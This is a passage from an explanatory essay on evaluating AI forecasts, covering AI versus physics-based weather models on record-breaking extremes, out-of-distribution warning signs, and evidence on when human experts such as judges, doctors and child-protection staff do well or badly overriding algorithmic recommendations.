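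The hospital can run a quicker test with old cases. Once a year, it can give its doctors records of past patients, without names or outcomes, and compare the new estimates with those that doctors made from the same records years before. Any consistent difference must come from the doctors, since the patients are the same. Weather services also compare their forecasts with simple baselines, which helps show whether larger errors come from storms that are harder to predict or from worse forecasting.

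Changes in how doctors practise can also look like model drift, because doctors' decisions help define the recorded outcomes. If doctors start ordering cultures and antibiotics for milder infections, the records will show more sepsis, and an unchanged model will seem to miss more cases. Before retraining the model, the hospital should have two reviewers apply one written definition of sepsis to a sample of old and new records, without knowing which are which. If they find the same rate of sepsis in both groups, the way doctors diagnose it has changed.

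## Judging forecasts of events outside past experience

Monitoring shows how well a model forecasts the kinds of events that occur during the monitoring period. A heatwave service also needs to know how well its model will forecast a day hotter than any in the training data, when many lives may be at stake and the model has no track record.

An out-of-distribution case is one unlike those in the training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple test, which counts a case as out-of-distribution if at least one variable is above or below every value in the training period. A broader test would also catch unfamiliar combinations, such as a hot and windy day when all the hot days in the data were calm. But a weather model has so many inputs that nearly every new day combines them in some unfamiliar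 way and would be flagged.

### Why a learned model might fail

Many different rules can fit the same training data. Suppose the hottest day in a town's records reached 38°C. The rules "tomorrow will be as hot as the air upwind is today" and "the same, but never above 38°C" fit those records equally well. They give different forecasts only when the air upwind is hotter than 38°C, so the records can't show which rule a model has learned. Training also does little to correct errors on extreme days, because it minimises the average error and extreme days are rare.

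The equations in a physics-based model hold at 43°C just as they do at 33°C. But the model depends on past experience to some extent, because it uses approximations for processes smaller than its grid, such as thunderstorms. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that approximations which work in most conditions may do worse in extreme ones.

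There are also reasons to expect learned models to forecast unprecedented events well. A model might learn from weak storms how wind, pressure and heat depend on each other, and the same relations might hold in strong ones. A global model also learns from data for the whole planet, so an event that breaks a local record may resemble one elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, forecast Dubai's 2024 rainfall well, although it was unprecedented for the city.

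### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI weather model can forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, which takes little enough computing power to train many times, and ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather. They trained one version on data from 1979 to 2015, leaving out all times when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, so this removed a quarter of the data, including the cyclones of Category 3 and above. To check that having less data was not itself the problem, they trained another version with a random quarter of the data removed but every strong cyclone kept.

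The researchers then tested both versions and a third, trained on all the data, on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, which is roughly Category 5 in ERA5. Each version made 255 forecasts per cyclone, using five separately trained copies and 51 slightly different starting conditions.

The two versions with strong cyclones in their training data forecast the fall in pressure fairly well, but underestimated it. The forecasts from the version trained without them barely fell below 980 hPa. If the cyclone's pressure was already below 988 hPa when the forecast began, this version predicted that the cyclone would weaken towards the range in the training data. None of its forecasts reached the lowest pressures observed. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

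The usual scores did not reveal this. The version trained without strong cyclones was about as good as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones, and even on the tracks of the strongest ones. A weather service that compared average scores would have had no reason to avoid it.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These did much better on that ocean's strongest cyclones than the version trained with no strong cyclones from any ocean, and the Pacific version matched the fully trained one on 3 of 13. The model could therefore apply what it had learned in one ocean to another. It could not apply what it had learned from the deep storms of the middle latitudes, which stayed in the training data throughout but draw their energy from a different process. The data needed to contain strong storms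 that worked in the same way, not just storms with equally low pressure.

This is one early model, and Sun and colleagues expect newer ones to share its weakness but have not shown that they do. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) gives a partial counterexample. Its rainfall model, StormGen, was trained without the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, but still generated storms more extreme than any in its training data. However, the researchers had instructed it to generate an extreme storm, so the result shows that a learned model can produce such storms, but not that it can predict when one will occur.

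### The case against AI models on record-breaking weather

Zhang and colleagues studied real weather instead of altering the training data. They compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution run of the European weather centre's physics-based model. They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond every value for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records over land, or about one in every 1,100 combinations of place and time, as well as 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

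The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all days, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts and see it as strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concludes that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

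### Averages, single runs and crying wolf

The main objection is that HRES and these AI models forecast different things. An AI model trained to minimise squared error does best by forecasting the average of all the outcomes that could follow from today's weather, whereas HRES calculates one of those outcomes.

Suppose a town's record is 40°C, and on each of 100 days the temperature is equally likely to be 35, 37, 38, 39 or 41°C. On average, 20 of those days will beat that record. The table shows scores for three ways of forecasting the temperature on these days. The typical error is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error.

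| Forecast | Records forecast | Of these, correct | Typical error, all days | Typical error, record days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average, 38°C every day | 0 | 0 | 2.0° | 3.0° |
| A single run, which gives one of the five temperatures at random | 20 | 4 | 2.8° | 3.6° |
| 41°C every day | 100 | 20 | 3.6° | 0° |

The average is the most accurate forecast over all days, but it never predicts a record and is 3° too low whenever one occurs. The same error would occur if 41°C were common in the training data, so extrapolation isn't the cause. The average falls further below the observed temperature when one selects more extreme days, so errors that grow with the size of the record don't prove that the forecasts are capped.

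The bottom row illustrates the forecaster's dilemma, which Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). If people judge forecasts only after disasters, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict disaster every day. In their simulation, adding a large constant to a perfect forecast raised its mean squared error from 0.67 to 6.96 over all cases, but lowered it from 2.12 to 1.61 on the highest 5% of outcomes.

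Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem. They also compared GraphCast with HRES on cases chosen because both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

The difference between averages and single runs explains why the AI models forecast too few records. It can't explain why HRES had smaller errors on records, because in the table the single run does worse than the average on record days. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information about extremes, a tendency to forecast too high, or more favourable reference data. Three papers from October 2026 help to distinguish between these possibilities.

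### The same models under different scores

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three AI models on the same 2022 cases, using the same reference data. Zhang also led the study that started the dispute. The table gives, for each model, the share of records it missed, the share of its record forecasts that were false alarms, and the number of records it forecast for each one that occurred.

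| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false alarms | Heat: forecast per record | Wind: missed | Wind: false alarms | Wind: forecast per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |

HRES forecast 50% more heat records than occurred. Zhang and colleagues had found that HRES generally came first, and Biegert and colleagues found the same when they scored only the records that happened. When they used a score that also counts false alarms, the AI models did better than HRES at longer lead times. That score isn't neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the record on opposite sides.

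For every 100 heat records, HRES caught 53 and gave 99 false alarms, while Aurora caught 27 and gave 11. HRES gave a little over three extra false alarms for each extra record it caught. A city that responds to warnings by opening cool rooms at small cost should accept the extra false alarms, but one that would have to close its factories might not.

Biegert and colleagues also separated how informative the forecasts were from how well calibrated they were. All the models' forecasts of extremes were about equally informative, with Pangu-Weather's somewhat less so, and they differed mainly in calibration. An earlier study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), recalibrated every model in the same way and found the AI models more informative in most settings. This weakens the claim that learned models can't detect an approaching record.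 A forecast of 39°C can be a good sign that a record is likely, if someone has checked what temperatures usually follow such a forecast.

### Comparing full probabilities

Comparing ensembles avoids the mismatch between averages and single runs. An ensemble is a set of runs that differ slightly, for example in their starting conditions, and the share of runs that break the record serves as the forecast probability of a new record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares the European centre's physics-based ensemble with two from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen. The comparison covers forecasts of record heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead.

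Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the heat records were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every physics-based run, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier. WeatherNext 2 also had a 24% better Brier score for records at 72 hours.

The Brier score is stronger evidence than the share of missed records, which covers only the records that occurred. An ensemble can lower that share just by spreading its runs widely. After Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, it missed only 9% to 16% of records, about as few as WeatherNext 2. But it then forecast records too often, and its Brier score improved by only 14%. This suggests that many of the original misses occurred because the ensemble was too narrow or too cool, which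 a weather service can correct without a new model.

The results depend heavily on the choice of reference data. ERA5 and the European centre's own analysis are both estimates of what the weather was at each place. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and the centre's analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The results above use the centre's analysis, on which the developers had fine-tuned the AI models. When judged against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score on records at midnight UTC.

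Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 had a 10% better Brier score for records at 72 hours and a 19% better one at 84 hours. This is the most convincing result of the dispute, since neither AI model had trained directly on the station data. But 50% to 52% of the station records were above every run in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble, partly because a forecast for a whole grid cell can't follow every local peak.

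The third October paper, *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one, using a score that in effect adds up Brier scores for every temperature above a chosen threshold. With the threshold at the old heat record, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better two days ahead. Their advantage grew to 55% to 62% when the threshold was raised by two standard deviations of the year-to-year variation in that month's hottest reading. If the AI forecasts were capped at the old record, their advantage should have shrunk as the threshold rose.

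But most of that gain came from days without extreme heat. At the higher threshold, the physics-based ensemble's probabilities of extreme heat were about eight times too high, and much of the AI ensembles' lead came from giving fewer false alarms. Only 28 combinations of place and time exceeded the threshold, and on those WeatherNext 2 was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble on a score of the whole forecast. But all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble on the 203 cases of extreme cold that occurred.

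Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated Zhang and colleagues' original comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. Zhang and colleagues had mainly scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own centre's analysis. On heat and cold records chosen from ERA5, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when every model was scored against ERA5, but larger errors when every model was scored against the centre's analysis. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

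### What remains unsettled

For heat up to five days ahead, the evidence now favours the AI ensembles on balance, and a health service shouldn't dismiss an AI ensemble's forecast just because it predicts record heat. But all three October papers rely mainly on data from 2022, and the European centre has since improved the resolution of its ensemble. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 published comparisons and still concluded that physics-based models are better at forecasting records, but they excluded preprints, including the October papers.

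The evidence on wind is weaker. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' comparison, three of the four AI ensembles were 16% to 19% better than the physics-based one at forecasting wind records two days ahead, and the fourth was 29% worse. At ten days and the higher threshold, only one still outperformed the physics-based ensemble.

Cyclone strength is a known weakness of AI weather models. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for a cyclone's position than the physics-based ensemble in about 90% of 41 storms from 2025. But the peak winds it forecast were too weak, while the physics-based ensemble's were within 10% of the reference on average. The official forecasts also have a better record on rapid intensification, which is another reason to be wary of an AI model's figure for wind speed.

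It is still unclear whether learned models can extrapolate in general, because a local record may be familiar to a model trained on the whole world. When London first reached 40°C, the training data already included such temperatures from Spain and India. The experiment that removed strong tropical cyclones everywhere from the training data was a stricter test, and the model failed it. A warmer climate is another strict test. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) describes a simulation of a 2017 Californian storm under future conditions, in which two of the AI models tested showed little or no ability to extrapolate. One of them lost almost all of the warming's effect within 24 hours. Nobody has yet repeated the cyclone experiment with an ensemble like WeatherNext 2, which would do more to settle the question than another year of local records.

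### Warning signs and how often they fail

The easiest check is to store the highest and lowest training value of every input and flag anything outside that range. This also catches readings in the wrong units. But the cyclone experiment shows how it can fail. While a future Category 5 cyclone is still weak, all its values are in range, so the check doesn't flag it when a warning would be most useful. Even when the pressure drops below 988 hPa, a check against the global range doesn't flag it, because the training data include pressures that low from winter storms at higher latitudes. A check against each ocean's own range would flag it, but would also flag cyclones that the model could forecast from training data on another ocean.

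Measuring the distance from the training data catches unusual combinations. Suppose that temperature and heart rate, each expressed as a number of standard deviations from the average patient (*z*₁ and *z*₂), have a correlation *r* of 0.6. The Mahalanobis distance *d* allows for this correlation:

*d*² = (*z*₁² − 2*r* *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *r*²).

A patient with a high temperature and a fast pulse, both two standard deviations above average, has a *d*² of 5. If the values follow a bell curve, about 8% of patients are at least that far from average. A patient with the same temperature but a pulse two standard deviations below average has a *d*² of 20, which about one patient in 22,000 would reach. Neither the temperature nor the pulse would trigger a range check, but the combination is very rare and deserves a second look.

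More elaborate measures of familiarity don't always work better. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019) that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves. In *Trust Issues* (2020), Dennis Ulmer and colleagues used real patient data to test whether many methods could identify groups of patients absent from the training data. Almost all gave unconvincing results.

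Disagreement within an ensemble takes no extra work to check and reflects uncertainty that the model represents, such as uncertainty about the starting conditions, but all the runs share the same gaps in the training data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all 255 forecasts from the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones wrongly predicted that the storm's pressure would stay above 980 hPa. Comparing several AI models may not help much either, since Zhang and colleagues found that they tend to make errors on the same events. A large difference between the forecasts of a learned model and a physics-based one is more informative, because the two are less likely to fail for the same reason.

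Missing data can hide other signs that a case falls outside past experience. Hospital software often fills in a missing laboratory value with a typical one, which makes an unusual patient look more like the patients in the training data. The system should therefore show the number of filled-in inputs beside its estimate.

A forecaster can also compare the first few hours of a forecast with observations. The 255 forecasts for Hurricane Lee showed the storm weakening from the start, when it was actually strengthening. This check requires no knowledge of the training data, but it takes a few hours, which may be too long to wait before ordering an evacuation.

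These signs are better for deciding which cases need a closer look than which forecasts to reject. Suppose one case in 500 is unfamiliar, and a check flags 80% of those but also 2% of ordinary cases. Only about 7% of the flagged cases will be unfamiliar, and the check will miss a fifth of the unfamiliar ones.

### Whether experts do better

Experts, like AI systems, have not seen unprecedented events. Reliable intuition requires long practice and prompt feedback, and neither is possible for an event that has never happened. But experts can reason from causes, look for similar events elsewhere, run a physics-based model and use information that the AI system has no input for.

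There is little direct evidence on whether this makes experts' forecasts better, because few services save the probabilities experts give to record-breaking events both on days when records fall and on days when they don't. Forecasters may, like AI models, tend to underestimate extremes. Hurricane Melissa is only one case, but their early figures for its peak strength were too low, even though most of the AI runs already showed a Category 5 storm.

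Reputation is a poor substitute for a forecasting record. Lerch and colleagues describe how, after the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press credited economists who had predicted it with superior ability. But if 200 commentators each predict a crash in one year out of ten, chosen at random, about 20 of them will have predicted any given crash by luck. Experts who miss a disaster can also be punished for it. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, though the scientists were later acquitted. That trial gives forecasters who remember it a strong incentive to warn too often.

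The case for relying on experts to notice that a situation is unfamiliar is stronger than the case for relying on them to forecast its outcome. In 2020, nurses' complaints led the University of Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts. The nurses could see that the alerts no longer suited their wards without forecasting the course of COVID-19.

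## When an expert should override the model

To override a model is to depart from its estimate in one case, often while the model is working well in general. The Michigan nurses, by contrast, objected to the sepsis model as a whole. Paul Meehl gave the classic example of an override in his 1954 book on clinicians and statistical rules. A formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but any sensible person who knows that the professor has just broken his leg would abandon that estimate.

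Meehl thought cases that justify overriding a formula were rare. In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), he explained why a broken leg is an easy one. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and a broken leg keeps nearly everyone home from the cinema, whatever their age or taste in films, for reasons that don't depend on a disputed theory. A clinician's impression of somebody's hidden motives has none of these advantages.

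An override is sound, then, if the person has a reliable fact, the model lacks it, and its effect is large and in a known direction. A formula for updating the odds brings these conditions together:

new odds = model's odds × (share with the fact among cases where the event happens / share with the fact among cases where it does not).

The weight given to an expert's observation must be based on cases with the same model inputs. Suppose a model gives a patient a 4% probability of sepsis, the hospital treats anyone above 10%, and a nurse sees that he has just become confused. Among patients with the same inputs, 30% of those with sepsis are newly confused, compared with 5% of the others. New confusion is therefore six times as common in patients with sepsis, so his probability rises to 20% and the doctor should treat him. But if nurses also mistakenly report confusion in a tenth of the patients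 who aren't confused, such reports are only about 2.6 times as common in patients with sepsis, and his probability rises to 9.6%, just below the threshold.

The model may also already account for part of the fact. If it uses breathing rate, and confused patients tend to breathe fast, the confusion adds less information than the nurse thinks. If the ratio among patients with the same breathing rate is only 2, the patient's probability would be 7.7%.

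People who know a fact the model lacks often compromise between its forecast and their own instead of working out how much the fact should change the forecast. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people blended their own judgement with an algorithm's. They relied on the algorithm too much when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less so. If a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema, and an observer who knows he has a broken leg puts it at 1%, averaging the two still gives him an almost even chance of going.

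An expert's feeling that a case is special meets none of the conditions. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl was answering, objected that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. Allport was right that knowing more about him could change the figure, but knowing only that he is unique gives no reason to raise it rather than lower it. By contrast, Swiss avalanche forecasters who leave out the model's draft because of rain can point to the rain and explain why the model can't handle it.

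### Scoring the overridden cases

The right test of an expert's overrides is to compare the expert and the model on the overridden cases alone. Suppose a doctor and a model each make a yes-or-no forecast for 1,000 patients. The model is correct for 850 and the doctor for 780. They disagree on 190 patients, and the doctor is correct for 60 of these and the model for 130.

| When the doctor overrides | Overrides | Doctor right | Model right | Correct forecasts in total |
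|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | – | – | 850 |
| Only with a fact the model lacks | 20 | 16 | 4 | 862 |
| Also when the case feels special | 100 | 48 | 52 | 846 |
| Whenever she disagrees | 190 | 60 | 130 | 780 |

The doctor is clearly a worse forecaster than the model, but her 20 well-chosen overrides produce a net gain of 12 correct forecasts. The 80 overrides she makes on a feeling are right 40% of the time, which is better than her record over all disagreements, but including them results in a net loss of 4.

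For probabilities, the same comparison uses the Brier score:

improvement = share of cases overridden × (model's Brier score − expert's Brier score, both on the overridden cases).

If a forecaster overrides the model in 5% of cases and scores 0.15 on them where the model scores 0.25, the overall score improves by only 0.005. A service that looks only at the average may therefore fail to notice even excellent overrides.

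Being right more than half the time is the standard for overriding the model only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Suppose a missed case of sepsis does nine times as much harm as a needless treatment. A doctor who treats ten patients the model would have left untreated prevents as much harm as she causes if just one of them has sepsis. To justify withholding treatment the model recommends, she needs to be right more than nine times in ten.

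*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) comes close to reporting this test. Thirteen ear doctors in Seoul diagnosed 100 photographs of eardrums, then diagnosed them again three months later with an AI system's answers. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 readings. In the second round, they accepted the AI's answer in 395 of those cases and were right in 96% of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33 (32%).

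The study doesn't report how many of the 104 rejected AI diagnoses were correct, but its other totals imply 64 to 69. The overrides therefore roughly halved the number of correct diagnoses in those cases. Senior residents were right in 47% of their overrides, professors in 42% and junior residents in 17%.

This was a hard test for the doctors, however. They saw only the photograph that the AI saw and could not examine or question the patient, so they had no chance of finding a decisive fact that the AI lacked. The test also excluded every photograph on which two specialists disagreed, which probably left out cases that the AI would have got wrong.

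*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) reported that US weather forecasters generally made large improvements when they changed a model's statistically corrected temperature by 8°F (4.4°C) or more. Forecasters probably make such large changes only when they have a definite reason. But they did not beat the best automatic combination of models available at about the same time, so other models already had some of the information they added.

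### When an override hides the outcome

Some overrides prevent anyone from collecting the evidence needed to judge them. If a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody will learn whether that defendant would have missed court or committed another crime. A similar gap arises when a doctor treats a patient against a model's advice, or when staff act on an alert. Overrides are easier to judge in storm forecasting, because the forecast doesn't change the storm's path.

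Comparing the judge and the algorithm only on released defendants doesn't solve the problem, because the judge chose whom to release. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids this selection problem in a study of 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm was a points system much cruder than current AI, but the study's method would also work for a newer model.

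Judges in that city worked in rotation, so among defendants arrested at the same time and place, chance largely decided who saw which judge. Each judge therefore had a similar mix. A judge who released nearly everyone had almost no missing outcomes. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against the share released, then extended the trend line to 100% to estimate how many defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if the court had released them all.

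The researchers repeated this for defendants below each risk score, which let them estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm had released only the safest 70%, 80% or 90%. They then compared every judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because otherwise a lenient judge would look unskilled simply for releasing more people.

The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. At the same release rates, their decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random.

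The 90% figure is more reliable than the 69% figure. It stayed at 87% or more when the researchers relied less on extrapolation, and was similar when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. The 69% figure has a standard error of 14 points. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges released. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, so the judges' choices may have been slightly better than chance.

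The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it at least as often as the other judges and were no more experienced. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, a vivid event that has no bearing on the next defendant.

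A judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise, which suggests that some judges are better at overriding than others. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, so the court could not simply have reserved overrides for them.

### Child-protection staff who had better records

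Overrides look much better in a study of staff who had facts the model lacked. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving staff on its child-abuse hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports to investigate. A software fault then fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the model should have given.

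For the highest-risk group, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of all the cases the screen placed in that group, compared with 57% of those the fault had placed there. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% when the correct score was higher and about 30% otherwise. After their visits, investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

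The 57% is less impressive, since staff still investigated most of the families that the fault had put in the top group. But the errors were usually small, and many of those families were probably at fairly high risk anyway. The correct score is also only what a working model would have given, so it doesn't prove what was happening at home.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff caught the errors because they could still open the original records and had learned to read them before the score existed. New staff who have always had a score may catch fewer errors. A hospital that shows only a single number and hides the raw data would also keep its staff from checking the score against the records.

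A later randomised trial in another US county tested whether a working tool helps. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children whose cases went to teams of about five workers. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a score for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

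The teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores, but their notes mentioned changes over time and family structure more often. Grimon and Mills think the score freed the teams to consider what was new in the latest report. Grimon and Mills's simulations suggest that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. This evidence is weaker than the injury result, because law and practice ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone.

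The trial also shows why forecasts should be kept separate from the decisions based on them. A team does not override the forecast if it accepts that a child is at high risk but sees no benefit in another investigation, perhaps because the family is already getting help. If the child later enters foster care, that confirms the score but does not show that a visit would have prevented the placement.

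### People with AI against AI alone

The bail and child-protection results fit a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision.

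The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One research team had used the same set-up for several tasks. In two of them, spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time. People were right about the reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. They classified the birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

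Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain the bird result, where people evidently knew which of their own answers to keep. Measuring against the better of two scores, like picking the best hurricane model in hindsight, may explain part of the average loss, but it doesn't explain the gains when people were better than the AI. Explanations and confidence levels from the AI made no significant difference.

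These experiments predate current AI systems, which outperform people on many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, letting people override freely will reduce accuracy more often than it did then. The ear study is some evidence for this, since the AI alone was right in 95% of cases and the professors who used it were right in 90%. But most of the experiments gave the person and the AI the same complete task. Only three divided the work in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to be evidence either way.

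### Following a wrong model and abandoning a good one

Experts can err by overriding a model too rarely or too often. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) defines automation bias as deferring too much to an algorithm and missing its errors despite having the information to catch them. Algorithm aversion means discounting an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it still does better than the human alternative.

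Measuring automation bias requires a control group, because doctors and AI systems often make the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in September 2026, doctors who could see the AI's suggestions gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of the 51 consultations where it was wrong (57%). Doctors who could not see the suggestions did so in 19 of 47 (40%). Seeing the suggestions may therefore account for about 16 percentage points, but that difference was not statistically significant.

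The format of the advice may matter more than its content. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology study, gave doctors a language model's output in several formats. When the model was wrong, doctors who saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses followed its first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, while those who saw the standard output followed it in 25% to 31%. A list may look like the product of a careful search, which could make doctors less inclined to do their own.

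*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, is the best-known evidence that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. The researchers asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and human ones, with money at stake. People who had seen the model perform, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. In a follow-up, the researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. A service whose forecasters are reluctant to use a model could therefore allow small adjustments freely and ask for reasons only for large ones.

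De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and control rooms, where someone could in principle find out the truth at the time, and algorithm aversion in forecasting. Yet one missed forecast, such as a storm that fails to reach Category 5 as predicted, is weak grounds for dropping a model.

Another, less obvious failure is to accept the model's answer only when it confirms one's own. Some cardiologists interviewed for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026) described trusting an AI system this way. A doctor who always does this gains confidence from the model but never uses it to correct a mistake.

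### Blame and the duty to oversee

People also consider who will be blamed. The economist Alex Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive algorithmic recommendations. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, which would make sense if judges expected less blame for a mistake that the algorithm had also made. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before they stood for re-election. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more often without making their decisions more accurate.

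In US malpractice law, the main question is whether a doctor gave the care that a competent colleague would have given. Courts have decided few cases about AI advice, so most of the evidence comes from asking members of the public to act as jurors. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer did this with 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). When the AI recommended standard treatment, doctors who accepted the advice were blamed less for a bad result than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the blame.

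In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues found that about 73% of mock jurors held a radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that the AI had detected, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this has a motive to accept every positive finding, including false alarms. But mock jurors judge a single bad outcome in hindsight, and they don't see the patients whom a doctor spared a needless operation by overruling the AI.

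The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical ones. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a hospital needs to check the amended timetable for its own system.

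The Act requires that people be able to override the model, but this doesn't ensure that they override it well. The bail judges had full authority to depart from the algorithm, and most of them made things worse when they did. A hospital has to keep a record of its oversight to know whether it helps patients.

### Keeping an override record

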